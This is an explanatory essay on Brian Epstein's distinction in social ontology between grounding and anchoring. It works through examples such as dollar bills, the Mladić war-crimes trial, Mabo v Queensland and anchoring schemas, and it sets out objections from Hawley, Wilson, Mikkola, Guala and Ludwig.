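# Grounding and anchoring: what makes social facts hold, and what sets up their conditions

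## What are social facts, and what does it mean for one fact to ground another?

Social ontology is the branch of philosophy that asks what the social world consists of and what makes it the way it is. It covers such things as money, courts, corporations, strikes and crimes. In *The Ant Trap* (2015), Brian Epstein, a philosopher at Tufts University, argued that a social fact raises two questions that philosophers had not kept separate. *Anchoring versus Grounding* (Epstein 2019) uses the example of the fact that Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general, is a war criminal. The first question is what makes him a war criminal, and the answer is that he ordered the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, during an armed conflict. The second is why ordering a massacre in a war makes anyone a war criminal, and the answer lies in treaties, statutes and court decisions. Epstein calls the relation in the first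 answer "grounding", a term from general metaphysics, and the relation in the second "anchoring". Anchoring is hard to understand without first understanding grounding, which is itself a contested notion.

### Facts, and which of them are social

In this literature, a fact is a piece of the world that a sentence can state. "The truck is red" and its French translation state the same fact, the truck's being red. Facts do not need anyone to state them. For example, the Earth had a moon long before language existed. Philosophers often write the fact corresponding to a sentence P as [P]. They call sentences true or false, and say that facts hold (or "obtain").

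Social facts are facts about groups, institutions, statuses and other socially made categories. Examples are the facts that a certain note is a dollar, that some drivers are on strike, and that nine particular people make up the US Supreme Court. People make these categories, but they need not know which things fall under them. Economists usually date the start of a recession months after it has begun, and trading societies went through slumps before anyone had the concept of a recession.

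Some social facts depend on more than the attitudes of the people involved. *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola, and Hindriks* (Epstein 2019) gives the example of a vote by Microsoft's shareholders. The result depends on what the shareholders want and how many shares each of them owns, and ownership depends on much more than what they think. They could all misremember their holdings and be wrong about who won.

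Hawley (2016), in *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap*, describes two extreme views of how social facts relate to the rest of the world. Both come up wherever philosophers think of reality as having levels. The first view is that the higher level simply is the lower one, so a strike is nothing but some people standing at a gate. This runs into trouble because drivers can also strike by obeying every safety rule so carefully that hardly any work gets done. The second view is that the two levels are independent, which leaves unexplained why they vary together. Most people in the field want a relation that gives, in Hawley's phrase, "intimacy without identity", and grounding is the leading candidate.

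### Two kinds of "because"

The word "because" can introduce different kinds of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) illustrates two of them with a truck drivers' strike. A causal explanation gives what brought the strike about, such as the way the employer handles payroll deductions and benefits. An ontological explanation gives what the strike consists in, which is the picketing. Hawley has a simpler example. A rabbit hops into the shrubbery because a predator is near, and it also hops there in virtue of all its parts moving there together, though nobody would call the movement of its parts a cause of the hop.

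Timing does not always distinguish causes from grounds. Hawley suggests that a natural way to tell them apart is that causes come earlier than their effects, while grounds are simultaneous with what they ground. Epstein's example of a footprint is an exception. Take the fact that a mark on a beach is a footprint at 5:06 pm on January 1, 2018. Some time before, a foot came down on the sand and made a dent. That event caused the shape of the sand, but it is also among the grounds of the fact that the mark is a footprint, because the same shape carved by the tide would not be a footprint. Whatever brought the walker to the beach is part of the causal explanation only.

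Many social facts are like the footprint in this respect. Someone is President because of a past election, and a note is a dollar because of a past printing. These explanations are ontological even though they involve causes.

### Grounding: full, partial, and more than one set at a time

Grounding is non-causal determination. The grounds of a fact are the facts in virtue of which it holds. (Philosophers disagree about whether grounding is itself a kind of explanation or a relation that stands behind explanations, as causation stands behind causal ones. Epstein treats it as a relation of determination, and little in the dispute about anchoring turns on the difference.)

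Some facts *fully* ground another when they adequately explain it with nothing added. In the usual example, [the bowl is brittle] and [the truckers are on strike] together fully ground the conjunction [the bowl is brittle and the truckers are on strike]. A *partial* ground is one of the facts that together fully ground another. The picketing is only a partial ground of the strike, because people with no connection to the company could stand outside its gates with placards without anyone being on strike. A full ground would also include, among other things, the fact that the picketers work for the company as drivers. Similarly, the facts that a massacre took place at Srebrenica and that Mladić ordered it are each partial grounds of the fact that he is a war criminal.

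On the standard definition, a fact is a partial ground of f if it fully grounds f either alone or together with other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a few dissenters, who think that some partial grounds cannot be combined with any other facts to form a full ground.

A fact can have several sets of full grounds at once. Epstein considers a computer screen displaying a red square on a blue background. This fact is grounded by facts about the arrangement of the pixels, by facts about clusters of pixels, and by facts about power going through transistors and diodes. Each set describes the same screen at a different level of detail, and each is enough to ground the fact. The fact could also have had other grounds, since a screen built in another way could have shown the same square. Social categories work similarly. Two war criminals may have no deed in common, and even for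 one of them, no single list of facts is the only set of full grounds.

The grounds of a fact have grounds of their own. Epstein's example is the fact that the President delivered the State of the Union address at the Capitol. This fact is partially grounded by the fact that the speaker was President, which is partially grounded by facts about elections across the United States. To conclude that the facts about elections partially ground the fact about the address, we have to assume that grounding is transitive, meaning that whatever grounds a fact's grounds also grounds the fact.

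Most philosophers accept this, but the metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer has a counterexample. A metal globe has a small dent. The dent partially grounds the globe's exact shape, and the exact shape grounds the fact that the globe is more or less spherical. Yet surely the globe is more or less spherical in spite of the dent. Jon Litland answers that the dent and the shape of the rest of the surface together fully ground the exact shape, and hence the rough sphericity, so the dent partially grounds both. This answer is a little uncomfortable, but the chain from the elections to the address doesn't seem to contain anything like the dent.

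### Possible worlds and factivity

A possible world is a way things could have been, down to the last detail. The actual world is the way things are. Some facts that hold in the actual world, such as the fact that there was a war in Bosnia, do not hold in some other possible worlds.

Worlds allow an exact statement of a property of grounding that philosophers call factivity:

If G₁, …, Gₙ ground f in a world w, then G₁, …, Gₙ and f all hold in w.

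A fact can be grounded by facts at other times and places. The footprint's grounds lie in the past, and the grounds of the President's address are spread across a continent. But for Epstein, grounding does not reach across possible worlds, at least for ordinary facts that are not themselves about what is possible or necessary. For example, a picket that could have taken place but did not grounds no actual strike. Epstein describes this as the prevailing understanding of grounding and admits that an opponent could try to revise it. His main argument that anchoring is a separate relation depends on this limit.

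A popular but disputed further claim is that full grounds necessitate what they ground, meaning that f holds in every world where its grounds hold. Factivity does not imply this. Alexander Skiles's argument against the claim can be illustrated with coins. Suppose that every coin in a jar happens to be silver. The fact that this coin is silver, the fact that that one is, and so on through the jar, together seem to explain fully why all of them are. But in another possible world, those same coins are silver and the jar also holds a copper one. The obvious reply is that the explanation was incomplete and should have included the fact that these are the only coins in the jar. Skiles answers that this fact has grounds too, and that the same difficulty arises for them.

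### Why not make do with necessity?

Defining dependence through possible worlds, without appeal to grounding, counts far too many facts as dependent on others. On this definition, f depends on g whenever g necessitates f, meaning that no possible world contains g without f. Necessitation is a clear notion, and philosophers have used it for decades. But 2 + 3 = 5 in every world, so every fact necessitates it, including facts about German Expressivist art. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the point with Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks what piety has to do with the love of the gods. Necessarily, if something is pious, then 2 + 3 = 5, but Plato would presumably have denied that 2 + 3 = 5 in virtue of anyone's piety.

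Necessity also fails to capture the direction of dependence. The city of Beijing exists in exactly the possible worlds where the set whose only member is Beijing exists, so each necessitates the other. But the set exists because the city does, and hardly anyone would say the reverse. An account that uses only possible worlds cannot express this asymmetry, which social facts also have. The drivers are on strike because they are picketing as employees of the company, and they are not picketing in virtue of being on strike. Hawley, who has reservations about grounding, judges that the attempt to capture dependence in purely modal terms has "hardly met with resounding success".

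### The sceptics

Some philosophers doubt that the notion of grounding is intelligible at all. Jessica Wilson raises a different objection in "No Work for a Theory of Grounding" (2014), and it has proved harder to answer. She thinks the notion is useless. As Kortabarria (2022) reconstructs her view in *A Defense on the Usefulness of ‘Big-G’ Grounding*, this is because grounding claims are too uninformative. For example, the claim that physical facts ground mental facts does not by itself settle even whether the mental reduces to the physical.

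Wilson prefers the specific relations that metaphysicians already had, which she calls "small-g" relations. These include the relations between part and whole, between determinate and determinable (as burgundy stands to red), and functional realisation, in which one thing plays the role that defines another. According to Cameron's *Do We Need Grounding?* (2016), she needs to add only a notion of what is absolutely fundamental. Hawley mentions a related suspicion that metaphysicians have described a role they want filled and then simply posited a relation to fill it.

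Cameron replies that Wilson's resources are too limited to describe how some parts of reality give rise to others. Stamatiadis-Bréhier denies that there is a competition. He defines grounding by its function of backing non-causal explanations, and takes composition, functional realisation and the rest to be the relations that perform this function. Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, explores how little one can mean by "ground" while keeping the notion useful, and suggests that some objections may apply only to the inflated versions.

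Wilson's advice is half right for social facts. Saying only that one fact grounds another doesn't explain how, since "grounds" covers nine justices making up a court, an election making someone President and a foot making a footprint. But it is hard to find a relation on her list that connects the printing of a note with its being a dollar. The printing is not a part of the note. Functional realisation comes closer, but a dollar's function is to pay for things, and where it was printed is not part of that function. Wilson could add a new small-g relation for such cases, but if it had to cover notes, presidents and footprints alike, it would look a lot like grounding.

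Mari Mikkola's doubt is narrower. In a 2019 paper on Epstein's framework, she objects specifically to using grounding in social ontology, and she is also unpersuaded that anchoring is an interesting philosophical tool. Much of Epstein's reply clarifies his terms. The closest he comes to a general defence is a passage about another of his tools, material constitution (the relation between a statue and its clay). He says that he is not seeking an austere ontology, that philosophers may later prefer other tools to today's best ones, and that he will use today's as long as they separate things which others conflate.

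That is a pragmatic defence, so its strength depends on the cases. In one of them, Epstein distinguishes the fact that the Supreme Court exists on a certain day from the fact that these nine people constitute it on that day. The Court could continue to exist if all nine were dismissed and replaced later, so the two facts cannot have the same grounds. Epstein complains that well-known accounts of social reality, including John Searle's, conflate them. Asking what each fact holds in virtue of is a direct way to find the difference, though perhaps, as a sceptic could reply, one can notice it without a theory of grounding.

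### What makes a note a dollar?

Epstein and Hawley both introduce the subject with a simplified example from Searle, in which a particular piece of paper, called Billy, is a dollar bill. In the simplified story, Billy is a dollar bill in virtue of the fact that the Bureau of Printing and Engraving printed it. This is the same kind of ontological explanation as the one about the footprint. The printing happened in the past and caused Billy to look as it does, but Billy's being a dollar also consists in its having been printed by the Bureau.

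Hasbro, the company that makes Monopoly, prints play money, and Hawley asks why its notes are not dollars. The answer has to explain why printing by the Bureau makes a piece of paper a dollar when printing by Hasbro does not. Facts about particular notes, such as where they came from or what paper and ink they use, don't explain this. The difference can hardly be a brute fact about the universe, so something must have set it up. Epstein calls whatever did so an anchor.

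## How do grounds, frame principles and anchors fit together?

In Epstein's framework, the fact that the Bureau of Printing and Engraving printed Billy is the *grounding fact*. (Hawley treats it as shorthand for a longer list, which would also include Billy's physical make-up and appearance.) The fact that Billy is a dollar is the *grounded fact*. A general principle, which Epstein calls a *frame principle*, connects the two: if something is a bill printed by the Bureau, that fact grounds the fact that it is a dollar. An *anchor* is whatever makes the frame principle hold.

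Frame principles generalise what Searle calls constitutive rules. In Searle's theory, people collectively accept a rule that bills issued by the Bureau count as money in the United States. Francesco Guala, in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds* (2016), summarises the theory by saying that Billy is money because it satisfies the rule's conditions and because we accept the rule. In Epstein's terms, the fact that Billy satisfies the conditions is the ground, and our acceptance of the rule is the anchor.

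Epstein endorses neither half of this. Epstein chose the example because many readers know it. He considers Searle's constitutive rules severely inadequate, and he does not think that collective acceptance will do as a theory of anchoring. Nor does he think that the toy account is right about dollars. Epstein leaves open whether being a dollar depends on a note's function, its features, its history or the process that produced it. (A perfect forgery has the right features and the wrong history.)

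Anchors alone do not produce any dollars. Ludwig's (2026) *Social Ontology*, a review of Epstein's 2025 book of the same name, discusses a toy theory of property from the book that shows this. The members of a community agree that any one of them has the exclusive right to use a tract of land if and only if she goes all the way round it and is the first to have gone round any of it. This agreement is the anchor, and it sets up a way of owning land. Nobody owns any land until someone walks round a tract as the agreement requires, and that walk is the ground of her ownership.

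### The trial of Ratko Mladić

In the dollar example nobody disputes the conditions, so it is easy to overlook them. In a courtroom people argue about them openly. Epstein asks the reader to imagine being a judge at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The prosecution relies on the massacre at Srebrenica, among other atrocities. Epstein then makes up two lists of claims that the defence might put forward. He gives the lists separately, but they line up almost one to one:

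| Claims that Mladić does not meet the conditions | Claims about what the conditions are |
|---|---|
| There was no massacre at Srebrenica in 1995. | Perpetrating such a massacre is not a war crime. |
| Mladić did not order it. | Ordering such a massacre is not a war crime. |
| He was a soldier following orders from above. | What a soldier does on orders from above is not a war crime. |
| His actions fall outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. | Only actions within the jurisdiction of a war crimes tribunal can be war crimes. |
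| Yugoslavia was not a state in 1995. | Only actions that benefit a state can be war crimes. |
| Yugoslavia was not at war in 1995. | Only actions in the context of war can be war crimes. |

If there was no massacre, the charge of ordering it fails whatever the conditions are. The claim about orders, by contrast, helps Mladić only if he had orders to follow and following orders excludes guilt. The defence "he was only following orders" therefore combines a claim about the man with a claim about the category. The same goes for the claims about jurisdiction and war.

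The claims on the left concern whether Mladić's actions fall within the category, and those on the right concern where the category's boundaries lie. This is not a distinction between particular and general claims, since Epstein's left-hand list also includes the general claim that there are no armed conflicts. That claim belongs there because, if it were true, Mladić could not have met a condition that requires an armed conflict.

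This distinction also differs from the lawyer's distinction between questions of law and questions of fact, which roughly separates what the law is from what happened. Epstein's counterexample is jurisdiction. The claim that Mladić's actions fall outside the jurisdiction of a war crimes treaty is about whether he meets one of the conditions, so it goes on the left, but courts would typically treat it as a question of law.

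Questions about the conditions can also require a lot of factual research. For example, Epstein thinks it is probably false that only actions in the context of war can be war crimes, even though this sounds like a truism. He says that a judge would have to investigate customs, enactments and past decisions to find out. Statutes are only one of several things that determine the boundaries of a legal category.

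### Three questions for the judge

From the two lists Epstein derives three questions:

1. Does Mladić meet the conditions for being a war criminal?
2. What are the conditions for being a war criminal?
3. What makes those the conditions?

For any social category K, let P₁, …, Pₙ be the properties such that facts of the form "x has P₁, …, Pₙ" ground facts of the form "x is a member of K". We can ask whether a particular x has these properties. We can also ask which properties they are, which is to ask for the *grounding conditions* of membership in K. Finally, we can ask what facts in the world make these the grounding conditions. Those facts are the anchors.

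Knowing what the conditions are is different from knowing what made them the conditions. A soldier with an accurate handbook could know exactly what counts as a war crime without knowing why those acts count and others do not. The two are easy to confuse because a lawyer might explain both by pointing to a treaty.

The questions also arise separately in real disputes. Epstein (2025), in *Social Ontology*, discusses *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1992. The Meriam people, who had lived on Mer Island since before British colonisation, claimed title to their land. The state of Queensland replied that there had never been native title there, and that if there had been, later legislation had removed it. For title to exist, the court required a system of law and land tenure and a continuous history of occupying and using the land. It looked at the islanders'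 practices. They had long built permanent structures along the coast, named and recognised villages, and followed settled customs about who was to live where. The court ruled that there could be native title.

All that evidence bears on whether the Meriam people met the conditions. Epstein goes on to ask whether the conditions were correct, and according to whose conception of law. Knowing every detail of life on Mer would not answer those questions.

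The separation is also much older than Epstein's terms for it. He finds it in Samuel von Pufendorf's *On the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), which treats what property "proceeds from" separately from the conditions under which someone owns something. Pufendorf thought property proceeds from tacit agreement. Since societies can agree on different things, they can have different conditions for ownership. If a hunter catches an animal on someone else's land, it belongs to the hunter in some societies and to the landowner in others. The same catch therefore grounds different facts about who owns the animal.

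Whether a fact is a ground or an anchor depends on its role, so the same kind of fact can be either. In the *Mabo* case, the customs of the Meriam people helped meet the court's conditions. On Mer itself, those customs presumably set up the conditions for having a plot of one's own. A law can be a ground too. In the lecture *Rebuilding the Foundations of the Social Sciences*, Epstein (2017) listed the grounds of the fact that the shareholders of Whole Foods voted to approve its acquisition by Amazon. The list included US judicial precedent and the US corporate code, along with raised hands, posted proxies and ownership stakes. He then asked separately what makes all these the grounds for a stockholder vote.

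This makes the framework harder to apply than the dollar example suggests. If the corporate code can be a ground of the vote, Epstein needs to explain why the Geneva Convention is not a ground of the fact that Mladić is a war criminal. His answer depends on what would be true of war criminals in worlds without the Convention, not on the Convention being law, since the corporate code is law too.

### The form of a frame principle

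In general form, a frame principle looks like this:

Necessarily, if x is C, that fact grounds the fact that x is K.

K stands for the social category and C for the grounding conditions. In Epstein's example, K is "war criminal" and C is committing "such-and-such acts in the course of a war". Because x is a placeholder, "x is K" is a fact-schema, the general form of many facts. Replacing x with "Mladić" gives a particular fact, that Mladić is a war criminal.

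The word *grounds* makes the principle stronger than an ordinary "if … then". Because grounding is factive, the principle implies that anything that is C is also K. The principle also gives the direction of dependence, which a plain conditional leaves out. Even if only things printed by the Bureau could be dollars, the Bureau would not have printed Billy in virtue of Billy's being a dollar.

Hawley thinks this extra strength is unnecessary. People who accept a rule or write a law need not think about grounding. They might simply accept that anyone who kills with deliberately premeditated malice aforethought is a first-degree murderer. For Hawley, that plain conditional and the fact that the gangster Whitey Bulger is such a killer are together enough to ground the fact that he is a murderer. She agrees with Epstein that the link between such killings and murder is not accidental, but explains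 this by saying that the conditional is itself grounded in our acceptance of it.

She is surely right about what legislators have in mind, but the wording affects what counts as a ground. On Hawley's version, the rule is part of what makes Bulger a murderer, along with the facts about him. On Epstein's version, only the facts about Bulger are grounds, and the rule states that they ground his being a murderer. A philosopher who wants to keep the anchors out of the grounds therefore has a reason to prefer Epstein's wording, while one who is happy to let them in can use Hawley's.

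Because the principle is stated with *if* rather than *if and only if*, it gives one way of being K and leaves room for others. Epstein allows that the full conditions for a category may be disjunctive (this or that or the other), so he can use a frame principle that mentions war while thinking it probably false that only actions in war can be war crimes. Ruling out war crimes in peacetime would require the further claim that there is no other way for an action to be a war crime.

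*Necessarily* means that the principle holds in every possible world, even though the facts that set up the category could easily have been different. Epstein argues that different practices would have set up a different category. If our practices with artefacts had been different, he says, we might have constructed the property of being a "shlamp" instead of a lamp, but what it takes to be a lamp would not have changed. Similarly, if the treaties and trials had been different, people might have used the words "war criminal" for a somewhat different group. Taken at face value, "necessarily" also covers worlds in which nobody set up the category, and this is the most disputed part of the framework.

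### Conditions, principles and two ambiguous terms

Epstein's critics complained that his terms were hard to keep apart. The difference between grounding conditions and frame principles gave particular trouble, and Epstein explains it by comparison with criteria of identity. A criterion of identity gives the conditions under which x and y, both members of some kind K, are one and the same thing. It often takes this form:

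∀x, y ((Kx ∧ Ky) → (x = y ↔ xRy))

In words, if x and y are both Ks, then x is identical to y if and only if x stands in the relation R to y. This whole sentence is the criterion of identity, and Epstein calls R the criterial relation. For example, if x and y are both sets, they are the same set if and only if they have the same members, so the criterial relation for sets is *having the same members*. The criterion and the relation are different things, but anyone who knows the kind and has one of them can easily write down the other.

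Frame principles and grounding conditions are related in the same way. The frame principle is the whole statement about war criminals, and the grounding conditions are only the part that replaces C, which is committing such-and-such acts during a war. Epstein concedes that a simpler toolkit could include just one of the two, but he keeps both for convenience because frame principles can get long.

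Two sets are identical exactly when they have the same members, but this is not an analysis of what a set is. Epstein says that grounding conditions are not an analysis either. Ludwig makes a related objection to the toy principle about property, considered as a definition. The principle specifies who owns which tract of land, but leaves out that the rest of the community defers to the owner's choices about how to use it. Someone could apply the principle correctly and still not understand what ownership is. This is not an objection to the principle as a statement of grounding conditions, but it does mean that there is more to a social category than its grounding conditions. Pufendorf already discussed the obligations that come with property separately from the conditions for owning it.

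The term "grounding facts" caused a different problem because, as Hawley points out, it has two readings. It can mean facts that ground something, as "working people" means people who work, or facts about what grounds what, as "causal facts" means facts about what causes what. The fact that the Bureau printed Billy is a grounding fact on the first reading, and the fact that this grounds Billy's being a dollar is a grounding fact on the second.

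This matters for anchoring. Collective acceptance cannot make it the case that the Bureau printed Billy. On Searle's theory, it might set up the connection between the printing and Billy's being a dollar. A reader who switched between the two meanings could think that anchors bring about the facts that do the grounding. Epstein admits that he had not noticed the ambiguity when he wrote *The Ant Trap*, though he insists that in the book he always means the facts that ground. Hawley had found that one of the book's diagrams fits one meaning and its caption fits the other.

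Epstein replies to Mikkola's worry about "grounding conditions" that he meant the term in the same way as "truth conditions". The truth conditions of the sentence "the ball is red" are what the world has to be like for the sentence to be true, and one can state them without knowing the colour of any ball. Likewise, the grounding conditions of a fact f are conditions such that any collection of facts that meets them grounds f. This definition is more flexible than the one in terms of properties of x, because it can cover cases like a shareholders' vote, which is grounded by facts about many people and things.

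He also corrects Mikkola, who took him to hold that a frame principle stays the same while the grounding conditions differ between possible worlds. The frame principle states those conditions, so they cannot differ while it stays the same. Only the grounds vary. In one world Mladić is a war criminal because of Srebrenica, and in another he might meet the same conditions because of a different atrocity.

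Guala raises a further ambiguity, between tokens and types. Billy is a token, and the dollar bill in general is a type. He argues that confusing the two leads Epstein into a pluralism about grounds and anchors that the book does not justify. In *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, Epstein defends several forms of pluralism and discusses how the distinction applies to social entities. The framework can mark the difference, since a frame principle is about dollars in general while the grounding fact in the example is about Billy alone. The term "grounding conditions" marks it less clearly, because Epstein uses it for both particular facts and fact-schemas and thinks the two cases differ only in how general the conditions are.

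### What anchoring connects

Grounding connects a collection of facts with another fact. It is less obvious what anchors are connected to, and Epstein offers several models. One is that anchors set up the grounding conditions for a fact or a fact-schema. Another is that they set up the frame principle that expresses those conditions. The most general is that anchoring holds between a set of facts and the grounding relation as a whole. Epstein does not choose between these models, and says that on all of them anchors determine a way in which facts of a certain sort are grounded.

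That description most clearly fits social categories that exist because a community has rules about them, such as property and money. Ludwig doubts that it fits group belief. Suppose a group's belief is simply the official position of its operative members. Ludwig finds it unclear what more there is to ask about how group belief is socially constructed, at least if the question is what makes the kind exist. It exists if some group meets the definition, just as planets exist if some object meets the definition of a planet. Groups could have had beliefs before anyone had the idea of a group belief.

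Epstein could reply that he is asking why those are the conditions, and that we can still sensibly ask why the position of the operative members should count, rather than what most of the members think. But a similar question about planets would seem to call for a definition, or perhaps a history of the word "planet", and hardly for an account of how people set planets up. Ludwig suspects that the things philosophers call social kinds have too little in common for one framework to fit them all. If he is right, asking for the anchors of a category already assumes that somebody or something had to set it up.

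For the categories that do have anchors, Epstein uses the distinction between grounds and anchors to reinterpret an old disagreement. Individualists such as John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper held that social facts are ultimately facts about individual people. Another tradition, from David Hume through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to Searle, explains the social world by the conventions, rules and attitudes that create it. Epstein thinks individualism is best understood as a theory of grounds and the other tradition as a theory of anchors, so the two are not rivals, though he finds both inadequate as they stand. Hawley does not accept that anchoring is a separate relation, but agrees that this reinterpretation is a real gain. Facts about individual people clearly do not fully ground the fact that Billy is a dollar, because Billy is a piece of paper, but what individual people think and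 do could still be enough to anchor the category.

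## What kinds of facts can anchor a social category?

If what individual people think and do can anchor a category such as the dollar, we can still ask which thoughts and actions do so, and whether every social category works the same way. *How Many Kinds of Glue Hold the Social World Together?* (Epstein 2014) compares two traditional answers using the rule that whoever first occupies an unclaimed tract of land owns it. The anchor is whatever makes first occupancy the condition for owning land, rather than putting up a fence or getting a grant from the king.

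### Conventions, acceptance and official practice

In Hume's account, the anchor is convention. Each member of the community sees that everyone will be better off if they all respect the claims of first occupants, notices that the others see this too, and so joins in a general pattern of respecting those claims. These shared beliefs anchor the rule. But Epstein notes in *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?* (2014) that Hume used "convention" both for the beliefs and regularities and for the principle they give rise to.

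Hume's theory is attractive because it needs only ordinary beliefs, which each person holds individually. *A Humean Social Ontology* (2018) contrasts it favourably with theories that rely on "we-intentions", a special kind of attitude that people have as members of a group.

The Humean theory has most trouble with categories that harm the people in them. A serf had little reason to think that serfdom was in the common interest, but he was still a serf. A Humean could reply that each serf did better by going along than by defying the system alone. This seems true, but it replaces belief in a common benefit with a weaker condition, that each person expects the others to conform. David Lewis and Guala have built theories of institutions on this condition. They treat institutions as equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of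 Philosophy's *Social Institutions* discusses these theories separately from theories of collective acceptance, of which Searle's is the best known.

For Searle, the members of a community have to accept the rule itself. In its basic form, his theory is:

Rule R holds in community c if and only if every member of c has the attitude "we accept R".

So first occupants own their land because each member has this attitude towards the rule that first occupants have the rights of owners. The members don't need to believe that the rule benefits them. (Searle later modified the theory to allow for collective recognition, which is less demanding than acceptance.)

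An obvious difficulty for Searle's theory is that people live under many conditions they have never heard of. Few Americans could state the conditions for first-degree murder, let alone for a variable annuity. A defender of Searle can reply that people accept in general terms that legislatures make law, and that this acceptance covers whatever a legislature enacts. That is plausible for statutes, but nobody enacted the conditions for a recession. Searle responded by treating recessions as by-products of institutional facts, which protects his theory by narrowing its scope.

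In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart observes that most laws depend on other laws. A vote in Congress can help anchor the conditions for a crime, but the fact that Congress enacted something is itself a social fact, and its conditions need anchors too. Hart thought this chain ends with a rule that nobody enacted and that officials use to tell what counts as valid law. The rule exists because officials regularly follow it, treat it as a standard, and criticise colleagues who depart from it. Epstein places Hart between Searle and Hume, since Hart requires both attitudes towards the rule itself, as Searle does, and a regular practice, as Hume does.

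Disagreement among officials is the hardest case for Hart. In *Mabo*, the Australian judges had to decide whether the common law recognised native title, which an earlier Australian judgment had denied. If the practice of officials settles what the law is, there seems to be no fact about which side is right when that practice is divided. Yet judges in such cases argue as though there were. Ronald Dworkin turned this into a general objection to Hart. A follower of Hart can accept that the law sometimes gives no answer and that judges then make new law, though judges rarely describe their work that way.

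### Many kinds of glue

Epstein thinks no single mechanism anchors all social categories. In the United States, he says, the anchors of a criminal law include the enactment of a statute, judges' interpretations of it and the record in the legal code. Other categories depend on customs, attitudes or features of the physical environment. He calls a general way of setting up categories an *anchoring schema*. A schema gives the types of facts that explain why categories of a given type have the conditions they do. On this view, Hume and Searle each described one schema and mistakenly took it to be the only one.

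Epstein's main evidence is a set of three categories with similar histories. Around 1500 the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius commissioned a slanted typeface, Aldino, from the punchcutter Francesco Griffo. Aldus also began to print classics in small, portable volumes. Other printers imitated and modified his slanted letters, and people came to call the general style italic. In all three cases people copied objects over and over, but Epstein thinks that the resulting conditions differ:

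| Category | Anchors | Condition for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Aldino | One family of copied letters, which people went on copying partly because its shared features did a certain job | Belonging to that family |
| Pocket book | Several families of copied books, whose shared features did the same job in each | Doing that job, perhaps with some of the shared features |
| Italic | Several families of copied letters, whose shared features did many unrelated jobs | Having the shared features |

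If someone who had never heard of Griffo drew identical letters from scratch, the letters would be italic but not Aldino. A modern Penguin paperback is a pocket book even if nothing connects it with Aldus. A scroll that fits in a pocket is not a pocket book, which is why the table allows for features as well as function.

Epstein also explains why the categories came out differently. People respond more consistently to appearance when many objects look alike but serve different purposes, and to purpose when the objects share one. He gives no data on how people sort letters or books, so his explanation is a reasonable sketch that still needs testing.

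The philosopher Ruth Millikan raises an objection that applies to the pocket book. In her view, a category is worth having if we can learn about some members by studying others. Copying from common ancestors makes this possible, because descendants inherit many features together. Objects from unrelated families that do the same job need not have anything else in common. Epstein replies that unrelated species of swimming animals attract predators that specialise in swimmers, and these predators push all the species towards further shared features. He thinks this happens even more easily in society, where people often care what an object does and not how it does it. For instance, shops could stock all pocket books on the same racks, and publishers would then make them to fit.

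He also replies, more generally, that no schema, including Millikan's, guarantees useful categories in every environment. A schema need only be "sticky enough" for practical purposes where people use it. This answers Millikan, but pluralism has its own difficulty because Epstein, unlike Hume, Searle and Hart, gives no general test for whether a fact is an anchor. Disputes about what anchors a category therefore have to be settled case by case.

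### Food rules and a folk dance

One cannot tell from a category's conditions what kind of facts anchor it. For example, Jewish dietary law and the unwritten food taboos of the United States have similar kinds of conditions, which concern what animal the food comes from and what happened to that animal. Under Jewish law, food from a pig is not kosher, and meat from a permitted animal is kosher only if the animal was slaughtered in the prescribed way. Most Americans regard guinea pigs and rats as unfit to eat, and would probably say the same of a cow that had died by the roadside.

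Food categories can have very different anchors. Epstein gives the example of kosher food, a category that a society's clergy might set up by decree. He adds that if God's decree set up the conditions, then that decree is the anchor, and the grounds stay the same. A believer and an atheist can therefore agree about which foods are kosher while disagreeing about what set up the conditions. Nobody decreed that guinea pigs are unfit to eat, but Americans don't serve them, shops don't sell them as meat, and the idea disgusts people. It would be a stretch to call this a convention for mutual benefit, and no officials are in charge of it. Searle could say that Americans collectively accept a rule against eating guinea pigs, but most of them have probably never considered one.

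When practice anchors a category, a single event can both ground a fact about the category and help to anchor the category itself. Suppose a couple dance a tarantella, a fast folk dance from southern Italy, at a wedding. Their steps ground the fact that someone danced a tarantella that evening. Generations of dancers established what counts as a tarantella by copying one another, and the couple's performance is part of that practice. It therefore also helps, very slightly, to anchor the conditions for being a tarantella.

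The performance helps anchor what a tarantella is through its steps and its place in the history of copying. It can have both without already counting as a tarantella, so the explanation isn't circular.

### Two kinds of individualism

Pluralism about anchors also affects the two theses from Epstein's reinterpretation of individualism. *Ontological individualism* holds that facts about individual people fully ground all social facts. *Anchor individualism* holds that facts about individual people fully anchor the frame principles for all social facts.

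Philosophers usually state ontological individualism in terms of possible worlds. On this formulation, if two worlds have the same distribution of individual properties, they must have the same distribution of social properties. Epstein treats this as a useful test of the thesis but not its full meaning, because social properties could vary with individual properties without depending on them.

He uses recycling bins to show that anchor individualism can be true where ontological individualism is false. In his town, a large blue plastic can on the pavement is a recycling bin, and a black one is for other rubbish. If he uses the wrong one, his neighbours scowl and the city may fine him. Suppose that only the residents' attitudes and habits anchor this arrangement. Then anchor individualism is true of recycling bins. But the fact that this can is a recycling bin is grounded in its being large,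 blue and made of plastic. Those are not facts about people, so ontological individualism is false of recycling bins.

Conversely, ontological individualism can be true of a social category while anchor individualism is false. Epstein's simplified condition for being a senior citizen is being at least 65, which is a fact about an individual. But the anchors for that condition might include legal documents and other things that are not facts about individuals.

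Epstein says that if either anchor individualism or ontological individualism is true in general, the other is very unlikely to be. Anchor individualists typically think of banknotes, boundaries and bins, where people's attitudes give a new status to something that is not a person. An ontological individualist has to exclude facts about such things from the social facts, or else count "having a blue can outside one's house" as a property of an individual. The two theses are in tension but not contradictory, and both could hold within a limited domain, perhaps for facts about mobs.

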